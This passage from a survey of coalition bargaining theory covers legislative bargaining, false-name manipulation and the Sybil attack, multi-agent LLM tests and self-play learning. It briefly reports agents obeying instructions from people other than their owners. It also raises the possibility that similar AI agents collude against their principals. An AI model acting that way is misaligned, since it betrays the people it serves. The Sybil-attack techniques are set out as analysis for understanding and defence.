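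The same scheme fails with two parties, because a proposer can offer its only opponent 95, which is better than waiting for 100. With three, the proposer can't offer both of the others more than 50. Ray gives a version for n parties, in which the party that refuses makes the next proposal. It works whenever the discount factor d is above 1/(n − 1), so with 11 parties a d just above 0.1 is enough. The same punishments can also support wasteful outcomes.

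Theorists usually restore a single answer by allowing only stationary strategies, in which a party always acts the same way in the same position, whatever happened earlier. In Shaked's game, the shares are then in the proportions 1 : d : d², or about 36.90, 33.21 and 29.89 when d is 0.9. Binmore and colleagues consider the restriction hard to justify, at least in two-party bargaining. If a party's strategy is to offer an even split but it has demanded 60 in every round so far, its opponent still expects it to offer 50 next time.

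### Buying a majority

In the split game, two parties can settle without the third. David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled this kind of bargaining in 1989 for legislatures with an odd number of members, n. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and all members vote on it. If a majority accepts, the division is final. Otherwise, all gains shrink by the factor d, and a proposer is again chosen at random.

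Suppose that members use stationary strategies, treat one another alike and agree at once. Before anyone knows who will propose, each expects 1/n of the total. If a proposal fails, that expectation is worth d/n now, so any member will vote for a proposal that gives it d/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own, pays d/n for each, and gives the other members nothing. It keeps

1 − d(n − 1)/(2n)

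With three members and d = 0.9, each will accept 30 dollars out of 100. The proposer offers 30 to one of the others, picked at random, and keeps 70. Each member has a one-in-three chance of getting 70 and a one-in-three chance of getting 30, for an average of 33.33, which matches the starting assumption.

The core is still empty, but C cannot upset a deal between A and B, because only the proposer makes offers and the vote is final. The proposer's advantage is large even in a big legislature. With no discounting, the proposer gets 66.67 percent of the total among three members and 50.5 percent among 101, where each of its 50 partners gets less than 1 percent. Baron and Ferejohn also considered an open rule, under which another member can propose an amendment before the vote. This reduces the proposer's advantage, as Squintani notes in *Models of Elections*.

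A better fallback can hurt a party under majority rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied a version in which talks may break down after a failed vote. Suppose this happens half the time, leaving A with 20 dollars and B and C with nothing, and delay has no other cost. A will then vote only for proposals that give it at least 23.64, while B and C will accept 18.18. B and C therefore always choose each other as partners, and A averages 27.27, compared with 33.33 if its fallback were also zero. If all three had to agree, nobody could avoid paying A more, and the fallback would help it. In experiments with three players, Miller and colleagues found support for several but not all of their main predictions.

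### How people play it

In laboratory experiments, proposers get more than their partners, but much less than the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, varied the players' votes, their chances of proposing and how much delay reduced the money. For three parties with equal chances of proposing and no discounting, the model gives the proposer 66.67 percent and its partner 33.33 percent, however many votes each holds, provided that any two form a majority. Gamson's law predicts a division in proportion to votes. Players responded to the changes more as the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts than as Gamson's law does, but partners refused the small shares the model assigns them and held out for a division that seemed more natural. An even split within the winning pair, for example,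 would leave the proposer with 50 percent, a quarter less than the model predicts.

The refusals are hard to explain by self-interest alone. If the three players are in the same position, they can expect no more than 33.33 dollars each on average from later rounds, however future proposers divide the money. A player who refuses 40 dollars must therefore expect special treatment later, care about more than money, or misjudge its chances.

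Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared an open rule, which allows amendments, with a closed rule, which does not. Under the open rule, agreement took longer and players divided the money more equally. Under the closed rule, play moved towards minimal winning coalitions, as the model predicts. Proposers got more than their partners under both rules.

Baranski and Morton (2025), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from every majority-rule experiment of this type through 2018. Because the designs varied, they could separate the effects of group size, discounting, voting weights and communication. They also estimated the formula for the proposer's share directly and found little support for it.

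Some of these departures could be rational if players' strategies depend on what happened earlier. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* examines that possibility for three players, a case in which experiments have found unexpected offers and delays. But allowing such strategies makes the theory's predictions less precise, as Shaked's example shows.

### Choosing partners as well as shares

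In Baron and Ferejohn's model, every majority divides the same total, so excluding someone wastes nothing. When a larger group can earn more, excluding someone can reduce the total. *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) lets each proposer name a coalition and a division of its value. If all its members accept, they take their shares and leave, and the remaining parties continue bargaining. If one refuses, that party makes the next proposal. In Akira Okada's 1996 model, the next proposer is chosen at random instead.

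That rule can change which coalition forms. Suppose any pair can earn 70 dollars, all three parties together can earn 100, and a party alone earns nothing. Assume also that d is close to 1 and that the parties use stationary strategies and treat one another alike. Adding the third party to a pair brings in 30 more dollars, so a proposer will include it only if it accepts 30 or less.

If the party that refuses an offer makes the next one, it is in as strong a position as the proposer. A pair then splits its 70 dollars about evenly, and every responder demands about 35. A third member would add only 30 dollars, so only a pair forms and the parties lose that 30. If the next proposer is chosen at random, a party that refuses may be excluded, so it will accept less. All three then join about two thirds of the time, and each party expects about 30 dollars.

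Chatterjee and colleagues proved that when a stationary equilibrium wastes nothing, its payoffs approach the core as d approaches 1. In this example the core is empty, because three pairs each working half a day would earn 105, more than all three parties can earn together. Under Chatterjee and colleagues' rule, very patient parties therefore can't entirely avoid waste in a stationary equilibrium.

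Waste is possible even when the core isn't empty. Suppose A and B can earn 80 together, C adds 20 if it joins them, and no other group earns anything. The core includes the split 40/40/20. If the discount factor d is 0.9 and the party that refuses an offer makes the next one, A and B will each accept 37.89. C could therefore refuse an offer and keep 24.21 in the next round, which is worth 21.79 now, so it won't join for less than 21.79. That is more than the 20 it adds, so A or B will leave C out when proposing first, and the 20 is lost. All three join only if C makes the first proposal.

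With random proposers, A and B leave C out in only about 12 percent of their turns, and this share falls towards zero as d approaches 1. *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada 2012) explains the difference between such games by whether they have "central" players, who belong to every coalition that forms in equilibrium. If a game has at least one central player, the waste disappears as the parties become more patient. A and B are central here, but nobody is central when any pair can earn 70.

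A party can also gain from delay. Suppose A can earn 50 with any one of B, C and D, while any two of those three can earn 100 together. Larger groups earn no more than the separate pairs within them. If whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, B, C and D each demand nearly 50, so an immediate deal would leave A with almost nothing. A does better by making an offer it knows will be refused. Two of the others then pair up and leave, and the remaining party can deal only with A, so A gets about 25.

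Under Okada's rule, parties using stationary strategies have no reason to delay. A proposer can offer every other party what waiting is worth to that party. Those amounts plus the proposer's own value of waiting can't exceed what the grand coalition earns, so the proposer never loses by making an acceptable offer. In *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, Kawamori (2006) treats the two rules as the extremes of one model, in which each party's chance of proposing next depends on who refused.

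### When parties hide what a deal is worth to them

All these models assume that the parties know one another's values. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. They assumed that the two values are independent, that neither party can be sure the buyer's is higher, and that both take part voluntarily, pursue their own interests and receive no outside money. They showed that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more.

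Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. One way to give both sides a reason to be honest is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can then get a better price by lying. But if the buyer values the item at 70 dollars and the seller at 40, the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 70, so someone else must supply the remaining 30. The average subsidy is 16.67 dollars, which equals the average gain from trade.

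Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure avoids the problem. In this example, the best procedure without a subsidy produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars above the seller's, and it captures 84 percent of the possible gains.

As more buyers and sellers of the same item join a market, the loss from traders misstating what it is worth to them shrinks quickly, because each trader has less influence over the price. The opposite can happen when everyone must agree to a shared project. If ten neighbours must all consent to pay for a footbridge, each has a reason to understate what it is worth to them and let the others pay. In a larger group, one person's answer is less likely to decide whether the bridge gets built, so understating becomes less risky. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of such a project going ahead can fall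 towards zero as the group grows, even when its total benefit almost certainly exceeds its cost.

Parties choosing partners can also misstate their alternatives. C can falsely tell A that B has offered it 40 dollars, and A may have no way to check.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. In games with three colours and nine proposals, the groups achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain, and language models from 2024 achieved 62 percent from the same starting positions.

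## From 2002: bargaining with parties whose identity is unknown

The players in Qian and colleagues' experiment hid how much they valued their chips, but each knew that it faced two others. On an open network, a party may not know how many others it faces. Suppose a caterer's agent needs two partners for a wedding and gets replies from two strangers, Birch and Cedar. The agent may not know who they are or who they work for. One owner may be using both names, which would leave the caterer with only one possible partner. Birch may be unable to cook for 300 guests, or may only want to learn the caterer's prices. If Birch takes the job, it may send false reports about how the work is going.

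Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. A digital signature can show that today's message comes from the same Birch as yesterday's, but it doesn't show whether Birch and Cedar are the same party or whether Birch can cook.

Some tests of bargaining agents hide identities. Meta's program Cicero played the board game Diplomacy online against people who did not know it was a program, and agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market, compete with rivals identified by pseudonyms. Agents can also fail to check whom they are dealing with. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tested language-model agents that had email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. Some agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners. An agent that did this in a negotiation might follow instructions from the other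 side.

### One owner with many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the trick of posing as several parties at once. He was writing about networks in which computers store copies of one another's files. Someone who entrusts copies of a file to three names on the network loses them all if those names belong to one machine and it fails. Douceur asked whether a computer can tell that two remote names belong to different machines when no trusted authority vouches for them.

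The only direct evidence that several names belong to different machines is that they complete a task one machine could not do alone. For example, the checker can send each name a different random number y and ask for two values, x and z, such that a hash of x, y and z ends in a certain number of zeros. A hash function turns data into a short string that looks random, so a machine can solve the puzzle only by trying many values. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the checker can verify an answer in one step.

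Douceur showed how an attacker can get around such tests. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's computing power can solve 50 at once and hold 50 names. The checker must also test every name at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzles for many names in turn.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If ten members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who has ten accepted names can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain many names if honest machines test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest machines. The attacker can treat them as 100 groups of ten and present a different name to each group. Ten honest machines then vouch for each name, so the attacker gets 100 names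 accepted.

Douceur concluded that large networks can't prevent the Sybil attack without a central authority, because their members would need nearly equal resources and would have to coordinate their identity tests perfectly. Nearly equal resources are even less realistic for AI agents, whose owners range from people with one laptop to companies with data centres.

### Paying for names or for skills

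False-name manipulation means gaining by taking part under several identities. Extra identities help in a vote, and they can also help without one, through the rule that divides the joint gain. A characteristic function assigns a value to each group of parties, so it can't describe what happens when one party takes part as two. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) therefore assigns values to combinations of skills, which can include resources such as vehicles.

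Suppose a catering job pays 100 dollars and needs a kitchen, a van and a driver. A owns the kitchen, while B owns the van and can drive it. Neither can do the job without the other, so each has a Shapley value of 50 dollars. If B registers the van under one name and the driver under another, there seem to be three necessary parties. Each now gets 33.33 dollars, so B collects 66.67 dollars for the same contribution. The nucleolus gives the same results.

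Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this if it always distributes the whole gain and gives equal amounts to parties that contribute equally. Such a rule has to divide the gain into halves when two necessary names appear and into thirds when three do.

Parties can also gain by posing as a single party. Suppose the job needs only a kitchen and a vehicle, and A has the kitchen, B has a van and C has a truck. As in the parliament where A held 50 of the 100 seats, the Shapley value gives A 66.67 and the others 16.67 each, while the nucleolus gives A everything. If B and C register as one party, A appears to have one indispensable partner, and both rules give that partner 50. Together, B and C gain 16.67 under the Shapley value and 50 under the nucleolus.

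One response is to calculate a payment for each skill and give each party the total for the skills it declares. Splitting or merging names then doesn't change the total. But a party may now gain by hiding a skill. If B owns both the van and the truck, B receives the Shapley value of 16.67 for each, or 33.33 in total. If B doesn't mention the truck, the van becomes indispensable and B receives 50.

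Yokoo and colleagues proposed the anonymity-proof core to stop all three tricks. For every set of skills that parties might declare, the rule's designer chooses a division among the skills that no group could improve on by leaving. Together, the divisions must also ensure that nobody ever gains by hiding a skill. In the example with two vehicles, the designer can meet both conditions by always giving the kitchen's owner the full 100 dollars. B then gains nothing by hiding the truck, because a van earns nothing even when it is the only vehicle.

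This protection isn't always possible. In the split game, even the ordinary core is empty. With four or more skills, the anonymity-proof core can be empty even if every possible set of skills has a nonempty ordinary core. Yokoo and colleagues also defined a weaker version that always exists and still prevents the tricks, but some groups may earn more by leaving.

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, offered a rule that always gives exactly one answer. It first calculates the Shapley value φ of every skill, assuming that all possible skills are present. When parties declare a set of skills S, each skill s in that set receives

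v(S) × φ(s) / Σ φ(t)

where the sum runs over the declared skills. In the example, φ is 66.67 for the kitchen and 16.67 for each vehicle. B gets 33.33 if it declares both vehicles. If it hides the truck, it gets 100 × 16.67 / 83.33, or 20, so honesty pays.

The drawback is that some payments look unfair. When only the kitchen and the van are present, the kitchen gets 80 and the van 20, even though the job needs both equally. The rule may also pay for a skill that adds nothing to the group, and Ohta and colleagues proved that some such payments are unavoidable. Suppose skills a and b together can earn 100 dollars, as can c and d, any three of the four skills, or all four, while no other pair earns anything. If only a, b and d are present, d adds nothing. If the rule therefore paid d nothing, a and b would share the 100. A party that owned a, b and c could then hide c and collect all 100. To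 remove the incentive to hide c, the rule must pay a, b and c at least 100 between them when all four skills are present. The same argument applies to every group of three. Adding up the four groups counts each skill three times, so the rule would have to pay out at least 133.33 dollars, which is more than the 100 that the four skills earn.

The new rule instead pays 33.33 to each of a, b and d. Agents a and b then have a reason to abandon d, since together they could earn 100 without d but get only 66.67 under the rule. The anonymity-proof core never gives a group such a reason, but it is much harder to compute. With 20 possible skills, the new rule stores 20 numbers, while finding one division in the anonymity-proof core means solving for about 21 million unknowns.

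Both solutions assume that the designer knows every possible skill and what each combination earns, and that no two names can declare the same skill. The last assumption is more realistic for a van than for a program, because a second copy of a translation agent can also translate and would pass any test of its ability. Yokoo and colleagues left the case of skills with several copies for later work.

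They also suggested that manipulation may be too hard to calculate, because deciding whether a party can gain from false names under the Shapley value is NP-complete. This seems a weak defence, because the result concerns the hardest cases, and B needed only simple arithmetic to see that using two names would earn more than using one.

### Learning what a partner can do

Even when each name belongs to a different party, the parties may not know one another's abilities. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier introduced a model of this problem in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation Under Uncertainty* (2004). Each party has a type, representing its abilities, and knows only its own type. It assigns probabilities to the others' types and revises them after seeing the results of joint work.

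Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, gave the example of a skilled carpenter, A, who can work with one of two electricians, B or C. A successful ambitious project is worth 1,000, a successful moderate one 500, and a failure nothing. The table shows A's beliefs about the electricians and each project's chance of success:

| Electrician's type | Belief about B | Belief about C | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
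|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Bad | 30% | 20% | 10% | 70% |

An ambitious project with C has an expected value of

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) × 1,000 = 540

A moderate project with C is worth 415. The best A can expect with B is 430, so A chooses C and the ambitious project, provided both electricians ask for the same share.

If the project fails, A multiplies the probability of each type C might be by the chance that an electrician of that type would have failed, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Failure is much more likely with a bad electrician than with a good one, so the probability that C is good falls from 50 to 22 percent, while the probabilities of medium and bad rise to 39 percent each. The best project with C is now a moderate one worth 391, which makes B, about whom A has learned nothing,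 the better partner.

A party that always picks the best-looking partner may never discover a better one, so information about partners is valuable. If A could learn C's type before choosing, it would work with C when C was good, for an expected 800, and with B otherwise, for 430. That averages 615 instead of 540, so the information would be worth 75. In practice, A learns by working with C, and after one failure it is still far from certain of C's type. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents weigh what a partnership should earn now against what they may learn from it for later rounds. Calculating this exactly is impractical, so they use several approximations.

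Different beliefs also complicate stability. B may think that C is an excellent partner while A thinks C is a poor one, so they disagree about what a coalition with C can earn. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's Bayesian core contains the agreements that no group would abandon given what its members believe. In the weaker of two versions, a group breaks away only if each member believes it would do better. Members agree on percentages instead of fixed sums because nobody knows how much the coalition will earn. They also have to agree on which project to pursue, since they may disagree about which is best. A coalition can be stable in this sense merely because its members are wrong about the alternatives.

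The model leaves out anything the parties might learn from the bargaining itself. If C asks for an unusually small share, A might have reason to suspect that C is bad, but in the model A's beliefs don't change until the work is done. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's *Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty* treats the offers as moves in a game with discounting, which makes the calculation much harder.

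### Whom to believe

A capable partner may still lie or, even if honest, leave out something important. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of both problems with the company's Claude models. In the first, a listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the conditions. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the facts, and one lied at a fixed rate about matters that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout.

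Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 percent of the time as the liar lied more often, while the smaller Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the accuracy of a listener that works out who is lying. Such a listener could, for example, ignore a scout once two others contradict it.

That method depends on knowing how many different parties are using the names. If one owner ran two of the four scouts, both could contradict an honest scout, and the listener would ignore the honest one. A real liar could also tell the truth until an important decision came up, which Anthropic's scripted scout did not do.

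The second test used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four copies of a model discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that favoured the better one. To choose well, an agent had to realise that its own information mattered, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model:

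| | Better option won a majority |
|---|---|
| Groups of Claude Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Groups of the other models | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | near 100% |

Most groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have found the better option half the time. A single agent could judge the evidence when it had all of it, so the groups failed because of how the agents shared evidence or how they treated what they heard. Anthropic notes that making agents more suspicious would not solve both problems. An agent that dismisses any report the others don't support will catch more liars, but it will also ignore the only agent with new information.

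### Recognising a similar agent

Two agents that know nothing else about each other may know that they run on the same model. The prisoner's dilemma is the easiest place to see whether this helps them cooperate. In it, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent gets one more point by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1 point instead of 2.

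Agents may still have reason to cooperate if they are similar. Suppose there is a probability s that the other agent will make the same choice, and that otherwise it will defect. Cooperating then earns 2s on average, while defecting always earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It holds under evidential decision theory, because an agent's own choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do, but not under causal decision theory, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

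In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 percent, and took ten answers from each model at each level. When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
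| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never at 0%; always from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of answers when similarity is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own scores and seldom about the total for both players, although the paper's title suggests loyalty. The models cooperated when they calculated that doing so would raise their own scores.

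The effect was weaker with three players. Each could keep one point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally. Claude never contributed, and DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42 percent of the time. Only Gemini contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60 percent. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the other two has a 50 percent chance of following, both will follow only 25 percent of the time. But this doesn't make contributing a worse choice than in the two-player game. A contributor loses half a point once the pool is shared and gains half a point from each player who follows. Contributing therefore still raises a player's average score whenever similarity is above one half, so the models' reluctance must have some other cause.

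The signal is also easy to fake. When Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma usually identified the score as meaningless, but when it reached 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

Genuine similarity scores varied with the method used to measure them. In one method, the score was the rate at which the models' answers agreed on a difficult test of expert knowledge. They agreed so rarely that the players averaged 1.02 points, barely more than if all had defected. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading one another's answers and reasoning on that test, the average rose to 1.62. The models had overestimated how alike they were. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also reports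 this tendency. The mistake left everyone better off in this game, but a dishonest party could use an inflated score to win an agent's trust and then defect. Similar agents might also use their likeness to collude against the people they work for.

### Identifiers and the case for anonymity

An obvious response to this uncertainty is to give agents verifiable identities. In the basic technique, an agent signs its messages with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (November 2026) proposes that each agent's identifier be a hash of its public key, and that an organisation's systems refuse any request without a key. In a simulation, 20 percent of requests from outsiders without credentials failed when there was no defence, and all of them failed once the system required an identity.

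An identifier made from a public key can show that the same key holder has come back, but not that two key holders are different parties. Douceur had already described such identifiers in 2002, and they did not change his conclusion, because anyone can make as many keys as they like. Counting parties requires someone to limit how many identities each party gets.

Proposals differ on what an identity should attach to. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents identified like any other software service, agents whose identity derives from the user they work for, and agents with portable identifiers of their own. The choice matters for coalitions because ten agents working for one buyer would look like ten parties if each had its own identifier, while identities derived from the buyer would reveal that they represent a single party.

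By late 2026 no general system was in place. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority to an agent, no US federal law on AI identity, and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Open networks are the hardest case, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), because commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and no participant can make them get an identity. An agent can therefore break a promise and return under a new name. Konjevod notes that anyone who can create false identities can also give them false reputations.

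Personhood credentials can limit how many parties one person can pose as. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed them in 2024 so that people could prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and the websites can't link the pseudonyms. A market could require every agent to carry its principal's credential and treat all agents with the same pseudonym as one party. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, began issuing a credential of this kind in 2023 to people who let a device scan their irises.

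Such credentials would make false names harder to obtain but wouldn't rule them out. People can lend or sell their credentials, and someone may be able to get one from each of several issuers. Credentials also don't work well for companies, which can create subsidiaries, and they can't stop two real people from secretly acting together.

Parties can have good reasons to stay unknown. A seller who recognises a hospital's agent can look up what the hospital paid last time and guess how urgently it needs a delivery. Small suppliers may want to explore an alliance against a large customer without that customer finding out. A compulsory identification system would also let its issuers exclude people from the market, and it would shut out agents that no issuer covers.

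Parties can sometimes prove the one fact that matters and keep the rest private. An agent might show that it has authority to spend 600 dollars without naming its principal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifiers that need no central provider, treats an identity as a collection of attributes and notes that agents seldom disclose all of them. Withholding attributes hides a party's identity best when many parties are bargaining. When there are only three, a request may reveal who made it, for instance if only one hospital in the region could need 40 ventilators.

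## 2018 to 2022: agents that learn to form alliances by trial and error

An agent that can verify who its partners are must still predict how they will behave. By 2018, programs trained through self-play, in which they play copies of themselves, had reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and two-player poker. In these two-player zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play is much less reliable preparation for games in which a third player can take sides.

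Self-play in such games usually aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only its own plan. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game each player has a plan that guarantees it some minimum average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that chooses at random with equal odds breaks even on average against anyone. If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all give a player the same payoff, and a plan from one works equally well against a plan from another, so it doesn't matter if the opponent learned a different equilibrium. Dafoe and colleagues describe these solutions as interchangeable.

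### Three players and no guarantee

This stops being true with three players, as *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows with a voting game. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the two in the majority win half a point each and the third player loses one point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1.

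An agent that learns in training to always choose 0 loses a point every round when it meets two others that learned to always choose 1. If it instead chooses at random, playing 1 with probability p, it loses an average of p points per round against two players who always choose 0 and 1 − p against two who always choose 1, so at least one of those losses is half a point or more. To break even against either pair, the agent has to find out what the other two players do, which it can't learn from copies of itself.

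Ge and colleagues proved that a learner that studies its opponents can secure an equal share in games of this kind if those opponents all use the same strategy and don't change it too fast. If either condition fails, there are games in which no learner can do so. Coalition bargaining will often violate both conditions, since the other parties play different roles and respond to each offer.

An equilibrium can also leave a player exposed to two others acting together. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) give an example in which A can relax or defend, while B and C can each attack A or each other. If A relaxes while B and C attack each other, their attacks cancel out and everyone gets zero. If only B switches to attacking A, it takes a point from A but loses one to C, so it gains nothing. The three plans are therefore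 an equilibrium. But if B and C both attack A, they gain a point each and A loses two. A would have lost nothing by defending, but it had no reason to learn to defend while B and C were attacking each other.

Self-play can still work without a guarantee. In 2019 a program based on it beat professionals at six-player poker. In experiments on a small version of poker, MacQueen and Wright found that the strategies self-play learns make the game behave much like a set of separate two-player contests, which may explain this success. Poker's rules also forbid players to team up, which removes the problem that matters most for coalitions.

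### Learning what a place in a team is worth

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents that learn only from their own rewards would divide gains as coalition theory predicts. Five agents each had a weight, and any team with a total weight of at least 15 could earn a fixed reward. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward in whole units. If every member accepted, the deal was binding, the game ended, and the agents outside the team got nothing. If any member refused, either a new proposer was chosen at random or the game ended and nobody got anything.

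In one of their examples the weights are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three agents reach 15, but only four of the ten pairs do: 6 and 9, 7 and 8, 7 and 9, and 8 and 9. The Shapley values, which average what each agent adds over all joining orders, are much less equal than the weights:

| Weight | Winning pairs it belongs to | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 15.0% |
| 7 | 2 | 23.3% |
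| 8 | 2 | 23.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 31.7% |

The agents learned over 500,000 games. For most of the 20 sets of weights that Bachrach and colleagues examined, the agents' average earnings were close to their Shapley values, although the paper shows this in scatter plots and doesn't quantify the fit. When power was very uneven, strong agents earned less than their Shapley values and weak agents earned more.

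Two further tests count against the explanation that the agents failed to work out how strong they were. A small neural network learned to predict the Shapley values accurately from the weights alone, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers gave the bargaining agents everyone's Shapley value. That leaves the bargaining rules, or the difficulty of learning while four other agents are also changing, as the cause.

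Bachrach and colleagues also calculated how purely self-interested players would divide the reward if the game had a fixed number of rounds. With ten rounds, two agents of weight 0.4, three of weight 0.2 and a threshold of 1, each heavy agent expects 31.5 percent and each light one 12.4 percent, close to their Shapley values of 30 and 13.3 percent. Because self-interest alone leads to nearly the same shares under these rules, the results don't show that the agents had learned to be fair.

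The learners also did better than simple hand-coded programs. In all-learner groups, each learner earned about a fifth of the reward on average. When a program replaced one learner, it earned 17.8 percent if its target share was proportional to its weight, and 18.5 percent if the target was based on Shapley values. These programs were weak opponents because, half the time, they rejected offers of exactly their target share.

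In another version, the agents moved around a grid and formed a team by standing in the same coloured area, where each announced the share it demanded. Earnings again followed the Shapley values. But when the agent with the largest weight started further from the coloured areas than the others, its share fell sharply, because the weaker agents had time to agree without it. The characteristic function lists only what each team can earn, so it does not account for when each agent arrives.

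### Why learners failed to ally

Bachrach and colleagues' agents never had to trust one another, because the game enforced every deal. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) removed that enforcement in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. They built on the social dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each has a reason not to. The reason may be greed, if a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, or fear, if a player who cooperates alone does worse than if neither cooperated. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that arises between two players in a larger zero-sum game when the other players' strategies are fixed.

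In their Matching game, three players each choose 0 or 1. If one choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half the prize each. If all three match, each gets a third. Suppose C always chooses 0. A and B can shut C out by both choosing 1:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | A ½, B ½ | A 0, B ½ |
| A chooses 0 | A ½, B 0 | A ⅓, B ⅓ |

A gets half the prize with either choice if B is certain to choose 1, but does better by choosing 0 if there is any chance that B will too. Learning agents start out choosing somewhat randomly, so A and B each find that choosing 0 wins slightly more of the prize on average and shift towards it, until both copy C and get a third.

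Greedy agents do even worse in a game called Odd One Out, where a player wins the whole prize if no other player makes the same choice. If C doesn't learn and always chooses 0, A and B could take turns choosing 1 and win every round between them. Instead, each learns to choose 1 every time, so C is the odd one out and wins every round.

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games of this form and found an alliance dilemma in 54 percent of them.

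They then tried a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour and on each turn must give one of them to another player or throw it away. When these chips are gone, the player who has received the most chips wins, and players who tie for first share the prize. If everyone throws everything away, each gets a third. Two players who exchange chips can tie for first and get half each. But if A gives B a chip and B then throws away its own chips, B can win the whole prize.

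Three independent learners quickly stopped giving and settled for a third each. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever a particular learner did, that learner found that the program returned its gifts and began to give, and the two shut out the third player. The learners could benefit from a partner that reliably returned gifts, but they couldn't learn to do this for each other.

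### What contracts changed

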